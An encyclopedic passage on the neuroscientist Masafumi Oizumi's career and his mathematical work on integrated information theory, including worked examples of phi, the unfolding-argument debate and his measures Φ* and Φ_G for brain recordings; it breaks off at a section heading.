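# Masafumi Oizumi: career and work on the mathematics of consciousness

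## Education, posts and collaborators

Masafumi Oizumi (大泉匡史) is a theoretical neuroscientist who builds mathematical tools for studying consciousness. He is an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, where he runs a laboratory. He is best known for a 2014 paper, written with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, that set out version 3.0 of integrated information theory (IIT), one of the most widely debated scientific theories of consciousness. Since then he has worked on estimating integrated information from brain recordings and on comparing people's experiences using their judgements of how similar things look. He now includes AI models in these comparisons.

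### The questions behind the work

Consciousness here means having any experience at all, such as seeing a red light, feeling a toothache or dreaming. A theory of consciousness has to explain why experience is present at some times and absent at others, and why it has the character it does. In a guide to its research staff, the University of Tokyo says Oizumi aims to quantify both the amount and the quality of consciousness. It says he wants a single theory to explain why consciousness fades in deep, dreamless sleep, what makes seeing feel different from hearing, and where in the brain consciousness is located.

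The first problem is hard because the brain stays active during sleep. RIKEN's press release *意識・無意識脳での神経のつながり方の可視化に成功* (2026) explains that neurons keep firing and responding to stimuli in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthesia, even though the subject perceives nothing. The release announced a study of mice by Oizumi, his doctoral student Daiki Kiyooka and a team at RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute. They recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once across more than ten areas of the cortex. During sleep and anaesthesia, overall activity fell, and neurons that were active together formed tighter groups with weaker links between groups. These links are correlations, so they do not establish which neurons influence which.

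Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The eye and the ear both send the brain electrical pulses, so the difference between how seeing and hearing feel must come from what the brain does with them. Any explanation is difficult to test because nobody can inspect another person's qualia directly. The number of neurons in a part of the brain is a poor guide to whether consciousness arises there. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds most of the neurons in the human brain, but people who lose it remain conscious.

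No theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth wrote in their 2025 survey of the field, *Consciousness science*, that understanding the biophysical basis of consciousness was still a substantial challenge.

IIT is Tononi's attempt at an answer, which he first proposed in 2004. It starts from experience, whereas most theories start from the brain. In *Integrated information theory*, Tononi (2015) begins with axioms, which are properties he takes to be essential to consciousness. He then infers postulates from them, which are requirements a physical system must meet to have experience. One axiom is unity. A person looking at a red ball has one experience of a red ball, not separate experiences of redness and roundness. The matching postulate is that the system's parts form a causal whole that cannot be reduced to them. Integrated information (Φ, or "phi") is what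 a system specifies as a whole beyond what its parts specify separately. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the degree that it has integrated information. Tononi holds that one could in principle work out, for any system in a given state, whether it is conscious, how conscious it is, and which experience it is having.

This puts IIT at odds with functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system's operation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* notes, the integration has to be physical and not merely functional. Two machines could therefore behave identically while only one of them was conscious. Tononi, Anil Seth and Ned Block argued in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious. Fleming quotes and partly disputes their article in *The Elusive Self*. Oizumi,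 who was not a co-author, had taken up the subject ten years earlier, in an invited talk in Potsdam in October 2016 on how to assess machine consciousness from the perspective of IIT.

Much of Oizumi's own mathematics rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin in the next room. There are two equally likely outcomes, and that amount of uncertainty is one bit. If a reliable friend calls out the result, the uncertainty drops to zero, so the mutual information between coin and report is one bit. If the friend calls out the result of some other coin, the listener learns nothing about the first one and the mutual information is zero. A friend who is right nine times in ten comes somewhere in between: about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. In symbols,

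I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X at the start and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left, on average, to someone who knows Y. With natural logarithms in place of logarithms to base 2 the same quantity comes out in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Two coins can illustrate integration. Each starts with an equal chance of showing heads or tails, and once a second each takes the face the other was just showing. Someone who sees both coins can predict both faces a second later, so the pair's present and future states share two bits of information. Someone who sees only one coin can't predict that coin's next face, because it depends entirely on the other coin. The two bits therefore belong to the pair as a whole. If each coin instead keeps its own face, the pair still carries two bits from one second to the next, but each coin accounts for one of them by itself, so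 no information belongs only to the pair.

This subtraction is only a stand-in for Φ, whose exact formula differs between versions of the theory.

### Tokyo, RIKEN and Wisconsin

Oizumi's curriculum vitae, Oizumi Laboratory's *Masafumi Oizumi*, lists a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Tokyo (2001–2005), followed by a master's degree (2005–2007) and a doctorate (2007–2010) from its Department of Complexity Science and Engineering. He did his doctoral research in the laboratory of Masato Okada, a physicist who works on neural information processing. There he studied mismatched decoding, which means reading information out of a signal with a deliberately simplified model that ignores some of its dependencies. He used the idea again in 2016 to measure integrated information.

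In April 2011 he joined Shun-ichi Amari's laboratory at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute on a three-year fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS). Amari, a mathematician, founded information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space with measurable distances between them. Oizumi later used this geometry to measure how far a system is from one whose parts do not influence each other. Amari co-wrote both 2016 papers in which Oizumi proposed measures of integrated information.

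Six months into the fellowship, Oizumi became a visiting researcher in Tononi's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he stayed from October 2011 to October 2013. The work on IIT 3.0 grew out of this visit, during which he remained a JSPS fellow based at RIKEN.

Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist who also studies sleep, contributed the theory, which was then about seven years old. Larissa Albantakis, a computational neuroscientist in the same laboratory, worked on it with Oizumi. They share first authorship of the 2014 paper, and Oizumi's curriculum vitae marks them as equal contributors. Albantakis kept working on the theory after Oizumi left and was first author on the 2023 paper that presented version 4.0.

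### Monash and Araya

From April 2014 to February 2017 Oizumi held a second fellowship in Amari's laboratory, as a RIKEN Special Postdoctoral Researcher. It also included a long stay abroad, with Naotsugu Tsuchiya at Monash University in Melbourne. The two published records agree that the stay ended in October 2016 but differ on when it began. The Oizumi Laboratory gives September 2014, while researchmap's *Masafumi Oizumi*, his profile in a Japanese directory of researchers, gives April 2015.

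Tsuchiya is an experimental neuroscientist who studies visual awareness, and he was an associate professor at Monash at the time. His lecture slides from August of that year, *Introduction to the neuronal basis of consciousness* (Tsuchiya, 2015), place consciousness where neuroscience, psychology, philosophy, complex systems and artificial intelligence meet. Before the visit, in July 2014, he and Oizumi had co-presented a session on IIT with Tononi, Albantakis and the neuroscientist Christof Koch at a consciousness conference in Brisbane. Tsuchiya linked the collaboration to experiments, first as a co-author of the two 2016 papers on measurement and later as joint senior author of a study of whether one person's red corresponds to another's.

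In March 2017 Oizumi left academic posts for two years to manage the basic research group at Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience. Its founder, Ryota Kanai, is a neuroscientist interested in human and machine consciousness. Kanai gave him a place in industry to do theoretical work, and the two have continued to write papers together. In 2020 they and Jun Kitazono published a faster way to search a network for its most integrated parts, and in 2025 Oizumi, Chanseok Lim and Kanai released a preprint that uses symmetry to describe qualia.

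### The Tokyo laboratory

Oizumi returned to the University of Tokyo in April 2019 as an associate professor in the Department of General Systems Studies in the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. He still holds that post in late 2026, according to his curriculum vitae, and RIKEN used the same title for him in February 2026. He has also stayed affiliated with RIKEN as a visiting researcher, according to researchmap.

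His group, the Oizumi Laboratory, aims to connect neural activity with subjective experience mathematically, according to its home page, *Bridging Brain and Consciousness through Mathematics*. Its best-known recent work compares how people judge the similarity of colours. Other projects have little direct connection to IIT. In a 2023 paper, the group used control theory to calculate how hard it is for the brain to move from one state of activity to another, and applied the method to brain scans of people doing various tasks. A 2024 paper linked brain rhythms to thermodynamic dissipation, which is roughly how irreversible a process is. When advertising for new researchers in December 2025, the group listed control and thermodynamics among its subjects, along with comparing qualia between individuals and translating information from one brain to another.

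### Grants and awards

The titles of Oizumi's grants show his interests moving from the level of consciousness towards its quality. His first project as principal investigator, in 2014, was to build a "consciousness meter" that would work across different conscious states. By 2020 he was leading a project on qualia. The table draws on his curriculum vitae, his researchmap profile, his entry in the national database of research grants (NII's *Oizumi Masafumi*), and the funding credits in RIKEN's press release.

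| Period | Scheme | Leader | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 – March 2017 | Young Scientists (B) | Oizumi | A consciousness meter for various conscious states |
| April 2018 – March 2022 | Scientific Research (B) | Oizumi | How split brains work, studied through information theory |
| October 2018 – March 2024 | CREST | Yutaka Komura | A consciousness meter based on causal structure and large-scale brain recording |
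| October 2020 – March 2023 | Transformative Research Areas (B) | Oizumi | Extracting from brain activity the structure that corresponds to qualia |
| From 2021 | Moonshot | Ryota Kanai | Freeing people from the limits of the body by extending physical and perceptual abilities |
| April 2023 – March 2028 | Transformative Research Areas (A) | Oizumi | How qualia structures correspond to information structures |

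CREST and Moonshot are Japan Science and Technology Agency programmes that fund large teams, and Oizumi is a member of those two projects but leads neither. The grant that runs to 2028 is his own, but it is part of a wider programme, "Qualia Structure", which Tsuchiya leads from the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International in Japan.

Most of Oizumi's awards date from early in his career. The Japanese Neural Network Society gave him its Young Researcher Award in 2006 and its Research Award in 2008, and his graduate school gave him a dean's prize for both his master's and doctoral work. The Asia Pacific Neural Network Assembly gave him a young researcher of the year award in 2012, while he was in Wisconsin. His most recent listed honour is the first prize of the Nikon JOICO Award, in 2021.

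## Theory: integrated information theory 3.0

The two coins in the previous section illustrate only one idea in IIT, that a whole can carry information its parts lack. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) sets out the theory's full procedure step by step and demonstrates it on small networks of logic gates, which switch on or off depending on their inputs.

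### The axioms

The procedure rests on five axioms, which the paper presents as self-evident truths about experience.

- Existence: consciousness exists.
- Composition: an experience has many aspects in combination, such as a red triangle on the left and a blue square on the right.
- Information: each experience is the one it is because it differs from others. Seeing pure darkness differs from seeing any frame of any film.
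- Integration: an experience is a single whole, as with the red ball described earlier.
- Exclusion: an experience has definite borders and flows at a particular speed, and there is only one at a time.

Oizumi and colleagues call the matching postulates unproven assumptions, so a reader can accept that experience is unified but doubt that their formula captures its unity.

### How the calculation works

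The calculation starts from a table that gives the probability of going from each possible state of the system to each possible next state. To fill in the table, one has to put the system into every possible state and see what follows, because it may never enter some states on its own.

The paper's main example has three logic gates, A, B and C. A turns on if B or C was on a moment earlier. B turns on if A and C were both on, and C turns on if exactly one of A and B was on. In the example's current state, A is on and the other two are off.

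The first step is to work out what the state of each mechanism (any gate or group of gates) indicates about the system's past and future. Since A is on now, B and C cannot both have been off a moment ago, which rules out two of the eight possible past states. A being on also raises the chance that B will be on next from one in four to one in two. In the paper's terms, A "specifies" these probabilities.

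To measure how much A specifies, the paper uses the earth mover's distance. If probabilities are pictured as piles of earth, one on each possible state, the distance between two sets of probabilities is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it goes. Two states are one unit apart for each gate on which they differ. PyPhi's *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, a guide to reproducing the paper's examples in software, gives 0.33 for what A specifies about the past and 0.25 for the future. Only the smaller number counts, so a gate needs both causes and effects within the system. The smaller number is zero if a gate receives signals from the system but sends none back, because its state then makes no difference to the system, or if it sends signals but receives none, because nothing the system does then affects it.

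The second step tests whether the mechanism is irreducible. One splits it by replacing some of its connections with random noise and measures how much the probabilities change. The mechanism's small phi (φ) is the change produced by the split that alters them least. For A, that split disconnects one of its two inputs and produces a change of about 0.17. One repeats the test for every set of gates the mechanism might carry information about, keeps the set with the highest φ for the past and for the future, and again takes the smaller of the two values. A mechanism whose φ is above zero is a "concept". The three gates can form seven mechanisms, and six of them are concepts. The exception is A and C taken together, which specify nothing beyond what each specifies alone.

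The third step does the same for the whole system. One cuts the connections in one direction, from one group of gates to the rest, and recalculates the concepts. Φ is the distance between the original set of concepts and the set left by the least damaging cut. In the example, the least damaging cut is from A and B to C. It destroys four of the six concepts, and Φ is 1.92.

The cuts are one-way because a part must both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it to be integrated. The paper compares a part that only receives signals to an employee who transcribes a company's board meetings. The board affects the employee, but he is not an integral part of it if he cannot give feedback.

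Finally, one calculates Φ for every possible set of elements. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest Φ, called a complex, is conscious. According to IIT, the complex's structure of concepts is identical to its experience, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness.

These results can depend on technical choices. In a larger network, the 2014 paper found a major complex and two minor ones. PyPhi now finds only one minor complex, because its developers changed how the program treats elements outside the set under study. A pair of gates that counted as minimally conscious in 2014 no longer does. According to *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, calculating Φ involves six nested steps of taking a minimum or maximum, and this procedure can give the same system more than one value of Φ.

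### The photodiode

The paper's simplest conscious system is a light sensor with two elements, a detector and a predictor. The detector receives two light signals and one signal from the predictor, and turns on if at least two of the three are on. The predictor copies the detector's previous state. When exactly one light signal is on, the detector turns on only if the predictor was on, so the two elements swap states at every step, as the two coins did.

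Suppose both elements are on. The detector's state then implies that the predictor was on a moment ago and will be on a moment from now. If noise replaced the connection, the predictor would be equally likely to be on or off. Turning that even chance into a certainty means moving half of the probability by one unit, a distance of 0.5. The distance is the same for the past and the future, so the detector's φ is 0.5. The same reasoning gives the predictor a φ of 0.5. The two elements taken together as a single mechanism add no further concept, so the system has two concepts.

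Now cut the connection from detector to predictor. The detector no longer has an effect inside the system and the predictor no longer has a cause there, so both concepts disappear. The cost of losing a concept is its φ multiplied by its distance from the "null" concept, for which every state is equally likely. Each concept is 0.5 from the null concept for the past and 0.5 for the future. The total is

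Φ = 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

Cutting the other connection gives the same result, so there is no cheaper cut.

IIT therefore implies that the photodiode is minimally conscious. Oizumi and colleagues stress that it would not experience light, because each element specifies something only about the other. A heat sensor with the same wiring would have exactly the same experience, which they describe roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this".

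Without feedback, the device is unconscious. If the detector responds only to light and passes its state to an output element that sends nothing back, neither element has both a cause and an effect inside the system, so there are no concepts.

Some critics think that attributing consciousness to such simple things counts against the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Whether this refutes the theory or reveals something new about consciousness depends on how much weight one gives to ordinary intuitions about what is conscious.

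### Changes from earlier versions

IIT 1.0, from 2004, covered only stationary systems, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. IIT 2.0 calculated Φ for a system in a particular state. In *Qualia*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) compared the probabilities specified by the whole system with those specified by its parts, using relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

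IIT 3.0 calculates a mechanism's integrated information separately for its causes and its effects, and takes the smaller value as φ. It distinguishes φ, which is calculated for each mechanism, from Φ, which is calculated for the whole system. It also measures the difference between probability distributions with the earth mover's distance instead of relative entropy. Oizumi and his coauthors argued for this change in 2014 on the grounds that it should matter to a system whether two of its elements differ in state or only one.

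These changes alter Φ even for the simplest system. McQueen and Tsuchiya (2023) calculate in *When do parts form wholes?* that two elements swapping states have a Φ of 2 in IIT 2.0, which matches the subtraction for the coins, and a Φ of 1 in IIT 3.0. A value of Φ therefore means little unless one knows which version was used to calculate it.

### What the theory implies about the brain

In the 2014 paper, Oizumi and colleagues use three more networks to suggest why the cerebellum does not produce consciousness and why consciousness fades in deep sleep. The first has six gates in three modules. Although signals pass between the modules, it breaks up into three complexes of two gates each. They compare it to the cerebellum, whose small modules work largely independently. The second has five identical gates, each connected to all the others. Its five concepts are all the same and its Φ is low.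 They compare this network to the cortex in deep sleep, when it behaves much more uniformly. The third also has five gates, but each has different connections. It has 30 of the 31 possible concepts and a high Φ, and they compare it to the waking cortex, whose areas are specialised but connected.

These networks show how the theory could explain the facts, but a handful of gates cannot establish that the brain works this way.

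The paper also shows that a network can form a complex while all its gates are off, because gates that are off still constrain the network's possible past and future states. On this view, neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to experience. Many other theories hold that neurons contribute only by firing and broadcasting signals widely across the brain.

### Machines that behave alike

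According to IIT 3.0, a feed-forward system, in which signals run only one way, cannot be conscious. Its first layer depends entirely on outside input and its last layer affects nothing inside the system, so neither can belong to a complex. The same argument then rules out the first and last of the remaining layers, and so on until none are left.

Oizumi and colleagues used this result to build a pair of networks that behave identically but differ in consciousness. One is recurrent and, in the state they show, contains a complex with a Φ of 0.76 and 17 concepts. The other is feed-forward and has no complex. It produces the same outputs as the recurrent network for at least four time steps, whichever of the 6,561 possible input sequences it receives. They built it by "unfolding" the recurrent network in time. Instead of using loops to retain the past, it passes each element's state along a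 chain of extra elements, one for each time step, so it needs far more elements and connections than the original.

Oizumi and his co-authors call the feed-forward network a "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that behaves like a conscious being but has no experience. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is conscious. If it could, they ask, why deny consciousness to a phone assistant that answers difficult questions and reports having feelings, while granting it to a patient who can barely follow an object with his eyes? In their view, one has to examine how a system performs its functions as well as what those functions are.

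Under the theory, some machines would be conscious, including a very simple recurrent device. The paper also argues that recurrent designs use fewer parts and learn more flexibly, which would help to explain why evolution favoured them.

### Limits the paper admits

The procedure needs complete information about a system whose parts have distinct states and change in distinct time steps. A brain is not such a system, and nobody can put one into every possible state. It is also unclear which parts and time steps to use, because the theory requires the scale at which integrated information is highest, and an experiment may record at a different scale.

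The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. Twelve elements can form 4,095 mechanisms. Each of these could specify something about any of 4,095 sets of elements, which makes almost 17 million combinations for the past and as many for the future, not counting the ways to split each combination. Oizumi and colleagues put the practical limit at about a dozen elements. Oizumi later tried to get round this problem with Φ* and Φ_G, measures that researchers can estimate from recorded data.

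The paper also leaves much of the quality of experience unexplained. It does not show how a structure of concepts would account for the look of a colour, or why seeing feels different from hearing. Its stated aim is only to begin characterising the properties of consciousness and of the systems that can support it.

### The unfolding argument

In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog used this kind of pair to argue against IIT. A recurrent network and its unfolded copy behave identically, yet IIT implies that only the recurrent one is conscious. Testing this would require independent evidence of what each network experiences, but in practice researchers rely on what subjects say and do, which is the same for both networks. The critics conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

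Hanson and Walker (2020) explain in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* that the problem affects any theory in which consciousness depends on a system's causal structure regardless of its outward function. Finding brain activity that accompanies consciousness would not help, because researchers identify such activity by comparing it with people's reports.

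The 2014 networks match only for a limited number of time steps, but this is a weak defence because every experiment ends. In principle, one could always build an unfolded network large enough to match the original for the whole experiment.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the argument assumes functionalism or behaviourism, and that a science of consciousness can also draw on first-person experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) describe a similar method, in which researchers start from their own experience, test the theory's predictions about the human brain, and then extend its conclusions to beings unlike themselves. Many sciences draw conclusions this way about things nobody can observe directly.

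Both sides accept that the networks behave alike, but they disagree about what can count as evidence. Doerig and colleagues argue that science cannot investigate a difference in consciousness that no behaviour could ever reveal. Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that a theory that explains human experience well can justify conclusions about systems whose behaviour cannot confirm them. Their reply shows how someone could come to accept IIT's conclusion about the unfolded network, but it is less clear how anyone could discover that the conclusion was wrong, since a rival theory might explain human experience equally well and imply that both networks are conscious.

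### IIT 4.0 and the pseudoscience dispute

The current version of the theory, IIT 4.0, appeared in October 2023. Oizumi is not among its sixteen authors, though their affiliations include Araya, his former employer. Albantakis and colleagues treat existence as a starting point, or "zeroth" axiom, keep the other four axioms, and add a new one, intrinsicality. It states that an experience exists for the one who has it.

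They also replaced the earth mover's distance with intrinsic difference, which they argue is the only measure consistent with the postulates. In the new version, system phi identifies which set of elements is conscious, and a separate quantity, Φ, gives the amount of consciousness. Φ is the sum of the φ values of the system's "distinctions", which replace concepts, and of the relations between them. McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, calculate that two elements swapping states now have a Φ of 4, from two distinctions and two relations worth 1 each. The pair is conscious under all three versions of the theory, but the amount of consciousness differs.

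A month before IIT 4.0 appeared, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to media coverage that presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that experiments had not tested its central claims. Other researchers, including some who reject IIT, thought the label was unfair. In 2025, critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" published *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* in *Nature Neuroscience*. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute was a clash between two paradigms.

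Calling IIT "pseudoscience" obscures a difference in how testable its claims are. Experiments can test some of its predictions, such as those about which parts of the brain support consciousness. Its claims about photodiodes and unfolded networks are much harder to test, and these matter most for machines.

### Would a computer be conscious?

The 2014 paper does not settle whether an ordinary computer could be conscious, because its proof covers only systems without feedback, and a computer's circuits contain many feedback loops. Graham Findlay, William Marshall, Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues addressed the question in *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness* (2024), which Oizumi did not co-author.

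They modelled a small network of simple units and a basic computer that simulated it perfectly. When they applied IIT to both, the network formed a single complex but the computer did not. The computer broke up into smaller parts with little integrated information, whatever it was simulating. They concluded that a conventional computer could match everything a person does, perhaps even by simulating each neuron in their brain, without having that person's experience.

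Their reasoning concerns the physical circuits, not the program. According to IIT, better software would therefore not make a conventional computer conscious in the way a person is, but a machine with differently organised hardware might be. This conclusion depends on IIT being correct. A functionalist would expect a perfect simulation of a conscious brain to be conscious too, and, as with the unfolded networks, the computer's behaviour could not show which view was right.

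## Measurement: integrated information in brain data

Calculating Φ in IIT 3.0 requires knowing what a system would do from every possible state, but a brain recording shows only the states that occurred during the recording. Oizumi's later measures of integrated information can be calculated from such recordings. The first, Φ*, builds on a method he developed for studying the retina before he began working on IIT, and the second, Φ_G, builds on information geometry.

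### Decoding with a simplified model

Oizumi published *Mismatched decoding in the brain* in 2010 with Masato Okada and three other researchers. Neurons tend to fire together more often than chance would predict. To extract all the information in their activity, a decoder needs the probability of each joint pattern, and the number of patterns doubles with every neuron added. The group wanted to know how much information a simpler decoder loses by treating the neurons as independent.

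They had already described the method and their recordings in a 2008 conference paper, *A general framework for investigating how far the decoding process*. They recorded from seven ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, in a salamander, and showed the retina a 200-second film of natural scenes 45 times. They divided the film into clips, noted which cells fired in each 5-millisecond interval, and calculated how much the firing revealed about which clip was playing. The simpler decoder kept more than 90% of the information with 100-millisecond clips, but only about 60% with ten-second clips.

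The second figure exaggerates the importance of correlations. Firing rates rise and fall as the film changes over ten seconds, so two cells that respond to the same bright moment will appear correlated over the whole clip even if they fire independently at each instant. The group demonstrated this with two simulated cells that always fired independently. When they cut the stimulus into one-second clips, the simpler decoder could not distinguish the clips, because each cell's average firing rate was the same in both clips. With half-second clips, it recovered almost all the information.

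Ignoring correlations can, however, make decoding worse. Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020), in *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, found that ganglion cells share more noise in light as dim as moonlight. A decoder that ignored this shared noise did worse with a group of cells than with a single cell.

I* is the information that a mismatched decoder can extract. When two cells carry the same signal, a decoder that treats them as independent counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. The formula for I* corrects for this by raising the decoder's probabilities to a power, β, and choosing the β that yields the most information. An older formula fixed β at 1 and could give negative values for large groups of cells.

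### From the retina to Φ*

In the retina study, the decoder used neural activity to identify something outside the brain. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, replaced the outside stimulus with the system's own past. Their measure, Φ* ("phi star"), is

Φ* = I − I*.

Here I is the mutual information between the system's present state and its state a short time earlier. I* is the information that remains when the decoder assumes that each part's present state depends only on that part's own past state. The difference is the information lost by ignoring the interactions between parts.

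When the two coins from the first section swap faces, I is two bits. A decoder that relates each coin only to its own past recovers none of this information, so I* is zero and Φ* is two bits. When each coin keeps its own face, this simplified decoder recovers all the information, so I* equals I and Φ* is zero.

Oizumi and his coauthors require any measure of integrated information, Φ, to satisfy 0 ≤ Φ ≤ I. It should never be negative, because the parts cannot supply more information than the whole, and it should never exceed I, because the system cannot integrate more information than it has.

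Adam Barrett and Anil Seth had proposed two measures for recorded data in 2011, and each breaks one of these requirements. The first subtracts the information in the parts from the information in the whole. Suppose that two binary units are always equal, are equally likely to be on or off, and each copy their own previous state. The pair carries one bit from one moment to the next, since knowing one unit means knowing both. Each unit also carries one bit on its own, so the result is

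1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit.

The subtraction counts the shared bit twice. With Φ*, ignoring the link between the units loses no information, because each unit's own past already predicts its present. I* is therefore one bit and Φ* is zero.

Barrett and Seth's second measure uses conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the past that remains once the present is known. It adds up this uncertainty for the separate parts and subtracts the uncertainty for the whole. Now take two units with no memory, whose values are random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and a correlation of 0.9. Their present reveals nothing about their past, so I is zero and integrated information should be zero too. The second measure instead gives

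−½ ln(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.83 nats,

because it picks up the correlation between the units at a single moment. Φ* is zero, as it must be when I is zero.

The same faults appeared in recordings from real brains. The team used electrocorticography (ECoG), which records electrical activity from electrodes on the surface of the brain. They had implanted 128 electrodes over the left hemisphere of each of four macaques, and combined neighbouring electrodes into 64 signals. They compared the measures for time gaps of 1 to 500 milliseconds in an awake monkey. Φ* stayed between zero and I, and peaked at a gap of about 20 milliseconds. The subtraction measure was negative for short gaps, and the conditional-entropy measure stayed large even as the value of I approached zero.

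This test shows that Φ* gives sensible results on brain data, but not that it tracks consciousness, because the team analysed only recordings from waking animals. Testing for that link would require comparing wakefulness with sleep or anaesthesia.

### Geometric integrated information

Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari proposed a second measure, Φ_G, in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (2015). The paper's final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016 as *Unified framework for information integration*.

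Φ_G compares the system with models in which the parts do not influence each other. In information geometry, the system's actual probability distribution, p, is a point in a space, and the models without cross-influences form a surface in that space. Φ_G is the distance from the point to the nearest place on the surface. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another name for the relative entropy used in IIT 2.0:

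D(p‖q) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / q(x, y)],

where x is a past state, y is a present state, and q is the simpler model. Φ_G is the smallest value of D over every q in which each part's present depends only on its own past. It is zero if the parts already evolve without influencing each other.

Removing different links from the model produces several established quantities.

| What the simpler model leaves out | Smallest divergence |
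|---|---|
| All influence of the past on the present | Mutual information, I |
| The influence of one unit on one other unit | Transfer entropy |
| All influences between parts | Φ_G |
| All influences between parts, and any correlation between their present states that the past does not explain | Stochastic interaction |

Transfer entropy measures how much one unit's past helps to predict another unit's present when the rest of the system's past is already known. Stochastic interaction is another name for Barrett and Seth's conditional-entropy measure. As the table shows, stochastic interaction can exceed I because it also counts correlations between parts at the same moment.

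The geometry also explains why Φ_G never exceeds I. Models in which the past has no influence are a subset of those in which the parts do not influence each other, so the nearest model in the larger set can be no further away than the nearest in the subset.

Adding up the transfer entropies between units is a simpler way to measure integration, but it can overstate the total. Suppose two units both turn on when exactly one of them was on a moment earlier, and both turn off otherwise. If all four past states are equally likely, the present state carries one bit of information about the past. The transfer entropy is one bit in each direction, which adds up to two bits. Φ_G is calculated by removing both influences at once, and it cannot exceed the one bit available.

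Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari call the influences "causal" in a statistical sense. They infer these influences from how well the past predicts the present, which does not prove that one part physically affects another. An unrecorded brain area that drives two recorded ones could make one appear to influence the other. In *Geometry of Information Integration* (2017), Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi later used the same approach to work out how four proposed measures of integrated information are related.

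### How the measures compare

The two requirements rule out some measures but do not single one out. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six candidates, including Φ* and Φ_G, on simulated networks of two and eight units. The networks differed in the strength and arrangement of their connections and in how correlated the noise was across units. No two measures agreed consistently.

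Φ* did well. In the two-unit network, it rose as the connections grew stronger and fell towards zero as the noise became perfectly correlated. The researchers wanted this second property because perfectly correlated units are copies of each other. In random networks, Φ* was highest with an intermediate number of connections. They concluded that it captures a balance between parts acting together and parts acting separately, and recommended developing it further. Barrett and Seth had designed two of the competing measures, but in this study one behaved erratically and the other mostly reflected correlated noise.

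Φ_G mainly reflected the strength of the connections. In the two-unit network, changing the noise correlation did not affect it, because the simpler model is allowed to keep correlations between the parts' present states. Φ_G is also harder to calculate than Φ*, because it requires a numerical search for the nearest model. Mediano and colleagues later corrected the formula for Φ* that Oizumi's team had printed for Gaussian data. The simulations in the 2016 paper agreed with the corrected formula.

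A high Φ* or Φ_G does not guarantee a complex network structure, which complicates the use of these measures on brains. Among six eight-unit networks, both were highest for a simple ring in which signals travel in one direction. They tended to be lower for "small-world" networks, which combine tight local clusters with a few long-range links.

The study also questioned whether a negative result is always a defect. The −1 bit for two identical units makes no sense as an amount of integration, but it indicates that the units duplicate each other's information. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) has since presented a framework that separates the ways a system stores, transfers and integrates information. Under this framework, a single number for integration leaves out much of what a system does.

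### How they differ from the Φ of IIT 3.0

Φ* and Φ_G are practical approximations to IIT's idea of integrated information, and they do not compute the Φ of IIT 3.0. Mediano and colleagues urge caution even about calling them approximations. Oizumi's team based Φ* on IIT 2.0, whose formula is simpler. Both measures describe what a system did during a recording, whereas IIT depends on what the system would do from every possible state. Neither measure identifies the concepts that, according to IIT 3.0, make up an experience.

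Φ* and the Φ of IIT 3.0 also differ for one-way systems. Suppose unit A tosses a fair coin at each step and unit B copies A's previous result. B's present state gives one bit of information about A's past, but neither unit's present state gives any information about its own past. I is one bit, I* is zero, and Φ* is one bit. In IIT 3.0 the pair has a Φ of zero, because B sends nothing back to A. The physicist Max Tegmark lists the same difference in his survey of possible measures, *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016). A high Φ* in a brain recording therefore cannot show that the brain has the feedback IIT 3.0 requires.

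Measuring integrated information also requires choosing how to divide the system. IIT uses the cut that loses the least information, but the number of possible cuts grows exponentially with the number of elements. Oizumi's team avoided searching through them in their ECoG study by treating all 64 signals as separate parts, which gives the highest Φ* of any division. Cutting off one small part usually loses little information because a small part holds little, so a search for the lowest value needs some correction for size. The 2016 paper leaves open which correction to use.

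### Searching for cores

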